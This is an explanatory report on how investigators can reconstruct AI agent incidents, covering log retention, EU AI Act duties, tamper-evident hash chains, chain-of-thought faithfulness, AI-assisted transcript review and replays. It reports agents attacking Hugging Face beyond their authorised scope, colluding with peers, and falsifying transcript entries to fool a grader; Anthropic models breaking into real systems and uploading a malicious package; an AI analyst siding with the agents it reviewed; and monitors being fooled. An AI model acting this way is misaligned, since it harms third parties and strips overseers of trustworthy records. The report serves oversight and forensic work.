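Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the supplier does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different positions on whether such agreements are safe for their strongest models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then its most capable models, according to IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*. In August, OpenAI previewed a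 safety system that works with zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing safeguards for zero-data-retention customers check each interaction separately. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. It sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, and staff do not see the customer's prompts or the model's responses.

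A signal of this kind could prompt an inquiry, but it could not show which email hijacked an agent or what the agent was trying to do. The same is true of the results of safety classifiers (programs that label suspicious content), which Anthropic keeps even under zero retention.

Even if the supplier retains nothing, the customer may run the scaffold and keep its own logs. A customer whose agent was hijacked by someone else has good reason to share them. But if the customer is the attacker, the suspect may hold the only full transcript.

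The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what investigators would lose if companies kept transcripts for only 30 days. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would still have had those of the attack, but not the notes from mid-May in which agents first asked each other for help. The records of Anthropic's April incident would have been deleted about two months before the company looked for it. Records of the January incident would have been gone even under a six-month rule.

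Investigators who arrive after the agent's logs have been deleted still have the victim's traffic, the records of the services the agent used, and perhaps the model, which may be enough to establish what happened. They will struggle to explain why it happened, because they need the original inputs to replay the incident. If they guess the prompt, the model may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the incident.

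### What European law requires, and from when

The three articles on logging in the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and data protection law can change the period.

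None of the three applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement
- August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

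The law firm Cooley attributes the first delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, which companies needed to show that they complied. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents change often, so whether they stay exempt will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significantly". High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without a significant design change.

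Many agents may never come under these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An office assistant does not become high-risk merely because it can read email and act without supervision. The logging duties therefore probably would not have covered Copilot in the EchoLeak case, or the agents OpenAI was testing internally.

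Article 12 is also vague about what a log must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must record the time of each use and who checked the result. The article does not mention an agent's reasoning or tool calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun see the Act as raising the minimum that investigators can expect to find, but how useful that minimum is for agents will probably depend on the technical standards.

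Since August 2025, European law has required providers of general-purpose models to document matters such as architecture, training methods and evaluation results. Its requirements to keep records of what an agent did take effect later. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order some companies to retain data, but such an order can preserve only data that still exists.

### Connecting an action to a user

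A complete log is of little use if the victim cannot find out who holds it, as happened to Hugging Face after the July break-in.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers as a way to trace an incident to the agent involved. Suppose an agent asks a bank to make a payment. The company running the agent attaches an identifier to the request, and the bank stores it with the transaction. If the payment turns out to be part of a scam, a regulator can get the identifier from the bank and match it to an "agent card", which describes the underlying system, this agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The regulator can then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

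Some identifiers might tell a shopkeeper only that the customer is an AI agent. An investigator needs an identifier that is unique to the agent, and probably cryptographic proof that nobody forged it. A bank dealing with the agent doesn't need to know the user's name. The bank could hold the identifier while the company running the agent kept the name, and an authority would connect the two only when it had grounds to do so.

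This scheme would work best for agents acting through ordinary channels. Users can run downloadable models on their own computers without attaching an identifier, and they can often strip watermarks from images. An agent may also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no reliable ways to detect when it has. The scheme would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by a route the company had not intended, so the attack could easily have lacked a label that the scaffold added to authorised requests.

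Identifiers also do not remove the need to retain records. They can lead an investigator from a payment to an account, but if the company has already deleted the transcript, the account holder's name may be all that remains. The name does not establish which version of the model was running, unless the card or the log includes the kind of attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe. They observe that the AI Act points towards attestation but does not define a mechanism for it.

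### Privacy, storage and the length of retention

Keeping every record raises serious privacy concerns. An agent that manages someone's email, calendar and purchases produces a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents may amount to information about their users, and that agents could be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could abuse this. Business customers also worry about trade secrets, and European data protection law restricts what anyone may keep.

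Cost is a weaker objection to keeping records, at least for text. At roughly four characters per token, a million-token transcript takes up about four megabytes before compression. Screen snapshots and repeated copies of a document store need far more space, and a large provider handles a great many runs. But a company could keep the text of an agent's actions much longer than the images without great expense.

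Ezell and colleagues recommend tiered log retention. Companies would keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. The initial period would be longer where harm is more likely or would be worse, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can spend money from a user's account, or reads material about weapons. Strict conditions for zero retention would limit how many customers have agents that leave no record with the supplier.

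Chan and colleagues also suggest tiered access, in which a regulator studying general trends might receive only statistics, while an investigator with a specific suspect could obtain identifiable records after showing a compelling need or getting a third party's approval. Finance offers a precedent, since the US regulator of commodity derivatives collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

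The weakness of tiered retention is that someone has to predict which agents will cause trouble. An agent's permissions are probably a better guide than its stated use, which the AI Act mostly relies on. EchoLeak, for example, worked because Copilot could read both an outsider's message and the company's confidential data. Summarising email seems harmless, so a rule based only on the assistant's purpose would have missed this risk, which a rule based on data access would have been more likely to catch.

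Four incidents at Anthropic and one at OpenAI are too few to determine how long records should be kept. Still, two of the five were discovered months after they happened, even though the companies involved had unusual expertise and access to every record. Thirty days looks too short for agents that can spend money, change other people's systems or send out confidential data, and six months is a more defensible minimum. Keeping full transcripts that long reduces privacy, which is harder to justify for an agent that only answers questions from public web pages. The supplier of such an agent could delete the text after a month and keep the times, model versions and tool calls, which would at least let a victim find out whose agent it was.

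## How far can investigators rely on an agent's logs and stated reasoning?

A company may keep every transcript and still give investigators a record that is partly false. Even if the record is accurate, the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour, and a large incident can produce more text than investigators could read.

### Falsified transcripts

METR's May 2026 catalogue included no agent that had erased evidence from its logs. Two months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face put considerable effort into tampering with theirs. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 percent) showed a command or result that differed from what had happened on the machine. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

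When the agents explained why they wanted to tamper, the reason they gave was to fool an automated grader that they expected to search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such grader, and the agents do not seem to have had human investigators in mind.

The true number is probably higher than 96. The researchers discovered by other means that the search had missed falsification by the agent that started the main message board. A thorough falsification might also leave no trace in the transcript. The researchers doubt this happened, because they would expect to have seen some moderately ambitious attempts too, and they saw none. That is reasonable, but it relies on the same imperfect searches.

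Once they began tampering, agents could falsify new entries in the transcript, but the researchers saw none of them remove existing entries, and the preparations for tampering stayed visible. An investigator can therefore give more weight to the part of a transcript before the first sign of tampering, and look for outside confirmation of what follows. Some agents tried to delete log files on the machines where they worked, but the transcripts that the researchers later read did not depend on those files.

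### Securing the record

The software that runs an agent's commands and reports the results needs as much protection as the archive where records are kept. In July, keeping records where the agent could not write to them would not have been enough, because the results were already false when they reached OpenAI's transcripts.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for METR, argues that if an AI system may be an adversary, its transcripts and stated reasoning are untrusted input, and companies should treat the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. But a METR researcher working inside Anthropic and playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled existing systems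 for monitoring agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found new weaknesses.

A hash chain makes later alterations visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash. In the log that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number, the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash, which the program computes from the first two and the entry's content. Here is an invented log of three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

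| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the client's email | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $5,000 to account 411 | 7c1e | b852 |
| 3 | Told the client that the payment was complete | b852 | 03da |

Suppose someone changes the payment in entry 2 to $500. An examiner who recomputes that entry's hash gets, say, 4f90 instead of b852, and knows that the entry has changed. If the forger replaces b852 with 4f90, the chain breaks at entry 3, which still contains b852. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, and would leave a gap in the numbering.

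A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards and produce a chain that passes verification. The examiner can detect this only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original last hash, 03da, kept out of the forger's reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that an append-only log run by an organisation for itself may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation. A company could address this by giving the latest hash to an outside party every hour, which would not disclose any of the log's contents.

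Hash chains also ease the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping records. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the operator can make the contents of old entries, including personal details, unrecoverable without breaking the chain. Investigators can still use the log to prove that the agent asked to do something and what the system decided.

### What a valid log can leave out

A hash chain can show whether anyone changed a log entry after it was written. It cannot reveal an event that was never logged or show that an entry was true, so it would not have exposed July's false results.

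*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's scaffold kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected given how hash chains work.

Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent writes one log, a separate server records approvals, and the firm's mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment, so an auditor can be fairly sure that the email complied with the firm's policy. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's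 records are complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim.

The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, even though the log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao advises investigators to report that the records do not show which of these happened, and to name the record that would.

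One well-documented exception is enough to refute a company's claim that its agent always follows a rule, but confirming the claim requires a record that the agent does not control and that would have shown any violation. Zhao suggests that technical standards require a named second writer to record every class of consequential action, including only the details needed for checking.

Comparing records is harder in practice than in the invented case. The transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A victim's server logs are useful for comparison, but an agent that broke into the server may have been able to change them too.

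### What the chain of thought can prove

An accurate transcript includes what the model wrote while reasoning. Investigators want to know whether this text is faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the model's behaviour.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often failed to mention the hint, with faithfulness as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*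 (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes argued that reading chains of thought was a valuable way to look for an intent to misbehave, but would miss some misbehaviour.

The experiments of 2026 separate the chain of thought from the answer that a user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a wider gap in three models:

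| Model | Chains of thought that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches, which can count a passing mention as an admission. Still, they suggest that an investigator who receives only an agent's final messages may miss most of what the agent wrote about its reasons. Investigators who demand records should ask for the raw reasoning and should not accept the agent's own summary as a substitute.

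An investigator can't use a single faithfulness rate to decide how far to trust a particular transcript, because whether a model has admitted to an influence is partly a matter of interpretation. *Lie to Me* measured faithfulness in two ways, and got 69.7 percent with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and 82.6 percent with an automated pipeline that relied partly on keywords. The results differed most for hints that invite a model to agree with the user or stay consistent with an earlier answer.

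The hint experiments also differ from agent incidents because a model can follow a hint without much reasoning, whereas breaking into a company's servers over several days takes a great deal. METR reported in June that the most capable models at the companies it examined cannot do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. If so, the plan for a complicated attack should appear somewhere in what the model writes, even if a bias that shaped the plan does not.

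The July transcripts are consistent with this. The agents discussed their attack at length and showed little sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, even while they worked on falsifying other parts of the record. Greenblatt and his colleagues aren't sure why. One possible reason they give is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to disregard whether a grader would read them. Investigators therefore need to know how a company trained its model before they decide how far to rely on the model's stated reasoning.

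An agent's stated reasoning is good evidence of what it had taken into account. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is therefore unlikely that these agents attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood the limits of their task.

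Motive is harder to establish. The AI analysts sorted the reasons of 100 agents, and most agents had more than one. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The text does not show which of these reasons would have been enough on its own. Sometimes even the meaning was unclear, as when one agent considered keeping a method off the message board to avoid a "service patch". The researchers could not tell whether it was worried only about a software fix or about people noticing.

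An agent's stated belief may also be a justification for something it would have done anyway, as Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5 suggested. Investigators can tell whether the belief drove the behaviour only by replaying the incident with the evidence changed. An omission from the stated reasoning proves even less, since the hint experiments show that a model can leave out an influence that changed its answer.

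Reasoning text may become less useful to investigators. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. Investigators should not assume that a new model's chain of thought is as informative as chains of thought were in July 2026.

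### When AI has to read the evidence

A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry had been that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all, and many were several times longer. The researchers say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

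The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Some of the mistakes systematically favoured the agents under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main analyst, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, labelled as temporary diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the team to review the episode, replied that the first might have overstated the concern,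 because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers found no specific case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule out deliberate deception and were not confident they would have noticed it. In simulations run by Anthropic, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Those scenarios were artificial, and nothing shows that the same thing happened at OpenAI. But an investigator would not normally ask a participant to summarise the evidence, and the conflict of interest is no smaller when the participant is software.

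### Finding the agent and the step

Several research groups have measured how well language models can find the cause of a failed run, a task they call automated failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often the model picks the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Agent accuracy is how often it names the responsible agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

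The standard test of whether a model can identify the step that caused an agent's failure is Who&When, which dates from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) says the test contains 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-designed system, and that human experts agreed on the correct attributions over several rounds. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 found the exact step in 31 percent of the logs from automatically generated teams and GPT-4.1 in 30 percent, even when they were given the correct answer to the original task.

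Simple methods still do poorly on this test. In October 2026, *DeFA* (2026) reported results for three models that judged each of the 184 logs step by step. They named the right agent in 41 to 47 percent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 percent, but came within three steps about 60 percent of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that direct screening by a language model identified the right agent in 53 percent of cases and the right step in 19 percent on the hand-designed system. Specialised methods score higher, and stronger models may too. An answer within three steps is useful to someone who will then read that part of the log, but if nobody checked it by hand, it would be a poor basis for a finding against a company.

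Larger tests have their own weaknesses. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know where the fault lies. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in the test that can give away the planted error. On another test, AFTraj, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on planted errors. It did worse than GPT-4.1 on failures agents produced themselves, which are the kind investigators face.

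All these tests are about finding one decisive error in a failed task. The July attack involved about 700 agents, many of which succeeded at what they were trying to do. Asking which step went wrong may be a sensible way to start investigating a faulty payment by a single assistant, but it doesn't suit an incident in which hundreds of agents shared discoveries and handed work to each other.

### Checking the analysts

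The simplest check is for people to read a random sample, but small samples can mislead. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) used fixed rules to flag faulty tool calls and compared the results with labels that a person had assigned without seeing the rules' results. The rules agreed with the person in 24 of 27 cases but caught only three of the six real problems. They raised no false alarms in the other 21 cases, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13 percent.

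Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. Greenblatt and his colleagues often ran early searches on only 10 to 30 transcripts to save time. If 96 transcripts out of 1,300 contain falsified entries, a random sample of 30 will miss all of them about one time in ten. If only six agents considered alerting a human, it will miss all six almost nine times in ten. Investigators therefore need to search the whole collection for rare conduct, then have people read flagged transcripts and some unflagged ones.

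Investigators can also have several models from different developers review the transcripts, since such models are less likely to share the same habits. At least one of them should have had no part in the incident. Where the models disagree, a person can read the transcript. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake. A company may also refuse to let a competitor's model process its transcripts. Investigators could avoid that objection by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

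Investigators can also measure how much a search misses by adding known cases to the data. If they add 50 transcripts known to contain falsified entries and the search finds 40, it has missed a fifth of them. If the same search finds 96 genuine cases, the true total is probably nearer 120. Zhao proposes testing auditors in a similar way, by planting known violations and then deleting some of the records to see whether the auditor still reaches the right verdict.

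The estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* gives good reason to doubt that artificial errors will be that hard to find, so the best test material would be transcripts from earlier incidents that people have already read closely. Few such transcripts exist outside the companies, and investigators would need to keep theirs secret because a model trained on them could recognise them.

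## How much access to the model do investigators need?

Logs can show what an agent did. To find out why, investigators usually have to run the model again or look into how its developer trained it. Greenblatt and his colleagues could do neither with the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and argue that investigators should plan around the level they have, because it limits every later step.

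White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and the records of how its developer built it. Usually only the developer has this. Grey-box access means having the deployment records, such as logs, system prompts, the document store and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. A business that runs an agent on another company's model has this access and is often the first to notice a problem. Black-box access means seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. Regulators and outside response teams tend to start with this level of access and depend on the provider for anything more.

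| Stage | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, saved versions, training data and settings, plus the deployment records | Logs, prompts, document store, tool calls and configuration | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Hash and sign the weights and data | Take dated copies of the document store, logs and configuration before they change | Keep transcripts, times and the version name that the provider reports |
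| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training examples, compare the weights with an earlier version, examine activity inside the model | Match logs against each other, reconstruct a prompt injection, replay inputs through the parts within reach | Probe the system with test inputs, or build an imitation of the model and study that |
| Reporting | A detailed causal account with reproducible findings | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction | A description of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

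A surrogate is a model that investigators build to behave like the original. It may reach the same answers by a different process, and there is no agreed way to calculate how far a finding about the surrogate holds for the original.

In practice, access is patchier than the table suggests. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the transcripts without the document store. Both the scheme and the ranking of evidence by how fast it disappears are proposals that nobody has yet tested on a body of real cases.

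### What each party could conclude about the financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the three levels to their invented advice firm, whose assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product and then made an unauthorised transaction.

The model's provider has white-box access and uses training data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which training examples contributed most to a given output. The results point with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples used to adapt a finished model to a particular job.

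The firm has grey-box access, so it compares its prompts, document store, tool calls and records of the transaction checks. It finds that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the steering on its own, and that the checks ran as configured. The firm therefore has medium confidence about what happened within its own deployment, but it cannot see the poisoned data.

The regulator has black-box access. It can study a surrogate to show that the harmful advice was systematic. But it can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the firm's inputs, and the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator has low confidence about the cause.

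The firm then files an incident report that gives a separate confidence level for each claim. This is good practice for any investigator, since a single overall rating would hide that the evidence is stronger for the poisoned data than for the other claims.

The confidence levels are the paper's own, assigned to illustrate the scheme. "High" may be generous, because the paper also warns that training data attribution is often approximate in large models and difficult for anyone else to reproduce. The levels also don't reflect who has an interest in the answer. Here the provider blames its own training data, which makes the finding easier to believe. If it had blamed the firm's document store, the firm could have tested that claim only in part and the regulator hardly at all. The firm's own finding is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a check can run exactly as configured and still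 let through a transaction that nobody authorised.

### METR's questions and the access they need

METR's July 2026 proposal deals with a narrower problem, in which an agent appears to have knowingly acted against people's wishes. The Decoder reports that METR divided the inquiry into two parts, the scope and character of the misbehaviour, and its root cause. For each of METR's questions, the table lists the kinds of access METR asked for that seem necessary to answer it.

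| | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and character | Which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards? | Transcripts and staff interviews |
| | How did the agent's reasoning develop, did it try to deceive people, and did copies of the model collude? | Complete transcripts |
| | Would it have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models, and the environments in which they worked |
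| Root cause | Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data and, for a more thorough inquiry, ablation |
| | Would the developer's planned countermeasures address the cause? | The ability to run the models with the countermeasures in place |

An environment is the set of files, programs and servers that the agent could use. Interviews matter because some facts may not be recorded in any logs, such as the training in collaboration that an OpenAI researcher mentioned to the outside team.

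METR's list does not exactly match the three access levels. An investigator who can run the exact model from any point in a transcript, but never receives a copy of its weights, has more than grey-box but less than white-box access. Much of the strongest evidence about the Anthropic incidents came from tests that need only this intermediate access.

### How a replay works

A replay runs the same model again under the conditions of the incident. For an agent, it would go roughly like this:

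1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before the harmful action.
2. Restore everything the model had at that point. This includes the same model version and settings, the system prompt, the whole conversation so far, the scaffold, and the documents and tools in the state they were in.
3. Replace outside services with recorded or simulated responses, so that the agent can't do the same damage again.
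4. Let the model continue for a fixed number of steps, and record whether it takes the harmful action.
5. Repeat this many times to get a rate.
6. Change one thing, such as a suspicious document, and repeat the whole set.

Even a careful replay may not match the original, because the model's output is partly random and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Reusing the original random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, helps only if the investigator knows it and everything else is the same. Providers may send requests to different versions of a model without telling the customer, and a simulated service may respond differently from the real one. A single replay with a different outcome therefore proves very little.

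Suppose investigators replay the financial assistant 20 times from just before the unauthorised transaction, and it makes the transaction in 6 of them. The estimated rate is 30 percent, but with so few runs the 95 percent confidence interval is about 15 to 52 percent. They then remove a suspicious document and run another 20 replays, in which the assistant makes the transaction once. This is only weak evidence that the document contributed, because if it made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in eleven, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. With 200 replays of each kind and the same proportions, investigators would know the first rate to within about 6 or 7 percentage points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference.

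Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. An assistant that makes a bad payment in one conversation in a thousand will make about ten in 10,000 conversations, but investigators would need about 3,000 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A company that runs 20 replays and sees no bad payments has shown only that the rate is probably below 14 percent.

### What replays added at Anthropic

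Anthropic used replays to examine three of its four incidents. The original runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Repeating a whole run hundreds of times would be expensive, so Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the runs.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to this plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent.

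Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Both models had the same misconfigured internet access, but a clearer statement of what was authorised would probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

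Replays can also show that good behaviour was partly luck. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of cases. Someone who had read only the transcript might have concluded that the model would stop whenever it recognised a real company. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions. But a model that continues past this point may keep continuing, and might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to what would happen.

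The same method can test a remedy before anyone relies on it. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. This suggests that one line in the opening instructions may not fix the problem.

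These rates are rough estimates. Anthropic's edits could not perfectly reproduce the original environments, and its replays began partway through the models' work, so some of the misbehaviour may have continued from what the models had already done. AI graders classified most of the results and may have been too strict or too lenient. Such errors would usually affect both sides of a comparison, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

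### Which version of the model?

A replay is informative only if investigators have the model involved in the incident. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. A regulator who received one of the newer models by mistake would have greatly underestimated how common the behaviour was.

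The public version of the right model may also mislead investigators. Anthropic's models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during the tests, as is standard for such exercises. The company found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. An outsider who tried to reproduce the attacks using a product with such safeguards would mostly be testing the safeguards.

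Model version attestation, a verifiable link between a behaviour and the exact model version that produced it, is meant to remove this doubt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not specify a mechanism. The provider could, for example, compute a hash of the model's weights and settings, sign it, and return it with every response. Investigators could then detect whether the provider had later supplied a different model, because the hashes would not match. They would still have to trust the provider's claim that the hashed model produced the response, unless special hardware or an outside party on the provider's premises could confirm it.

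Attestation can identify a model's version, but it does not preserve the model. If a provider deletes a retired model, investigators can still read old transcripts and test related models, but they can no longer measure how often the original would have repeated the behaviour, or whether a proposed fix would have worked on it.

Encrypting a model is less final than deleting it. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and if it kept the key, it could presumably allow controlled tests later. Storing the weights is also fairly cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking two bytes, needs about two terabytes. Running the model again takes far more equipment, as well as the original scaffold and environment, which are easier to lose because companies keep changing them. Companies should therefore preserve the weights, scaffold and environment together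 after a serious incident, even if the model was unfinished. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which is one reason the company had not yet studied that incident as closely as the others.

### Looking for causes in training

Replays show what sets off a behaviour in a particular situation. To learn how the model came to behave that way, investigators have to look at its training.

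Investigators can start by searching the training data. METR proposes using prompt-based classifiers, in which a language model reads each training transcript and answers a fixed question about it, such as whether the agent left its sandbox. This would show how often similar incidents happened during training. When Anthropic searched for the origin of its models' biased reasoning, it found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. But biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it.

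An ablation is a stronger test. The developer retrains the model without a suspected cause and compares the result with the original. For the financial assistant, the developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on the full set of examples and another copy without the suspicious ones, then give both the same clients. If only the first copy steers clients towards the fraudulent product, the suspicious examples are almost certainly a cause.

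Fine-tuning is usually cheap enough to repeat. Retraining a leading model from scratch is far too expensive for most investigations, so investigators would have to start from a late saved version or use a smaller model, and either might behave differently. Ablation results can also be misleading when causes interact. If either of two causes is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing. If both are necessary, as OpenAI suspected with the changes that made GPT-4o flatter its users, removing either one stops the behaviour, and investigators would be wrong to call that one the root cause.

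In a related experiment, Anthropic added more alignment training to reinforcement learning and found that biased reasoning became less common on a new test. This is useful evidence for a remedy, but it does not show where the biased reasoning came from.

Access to a model's internal activity has been less useful so far. Anthropic used tools that translate this activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions, and it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more. But the answers can depend on how the model is questioned. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers under normal questioning, and in 27 percent when Anthropic told it that its answer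 was a private note.

For most incidents, investigators should first ask for complete transcripts and a way to run the exact model involved. They also need searches of the training data when the behaviour could affect other models or products. A copy of the weights seems worth demanding only when they suspect tampering or can't trust the company to run the tests.

### Trade secrets, security and personal data

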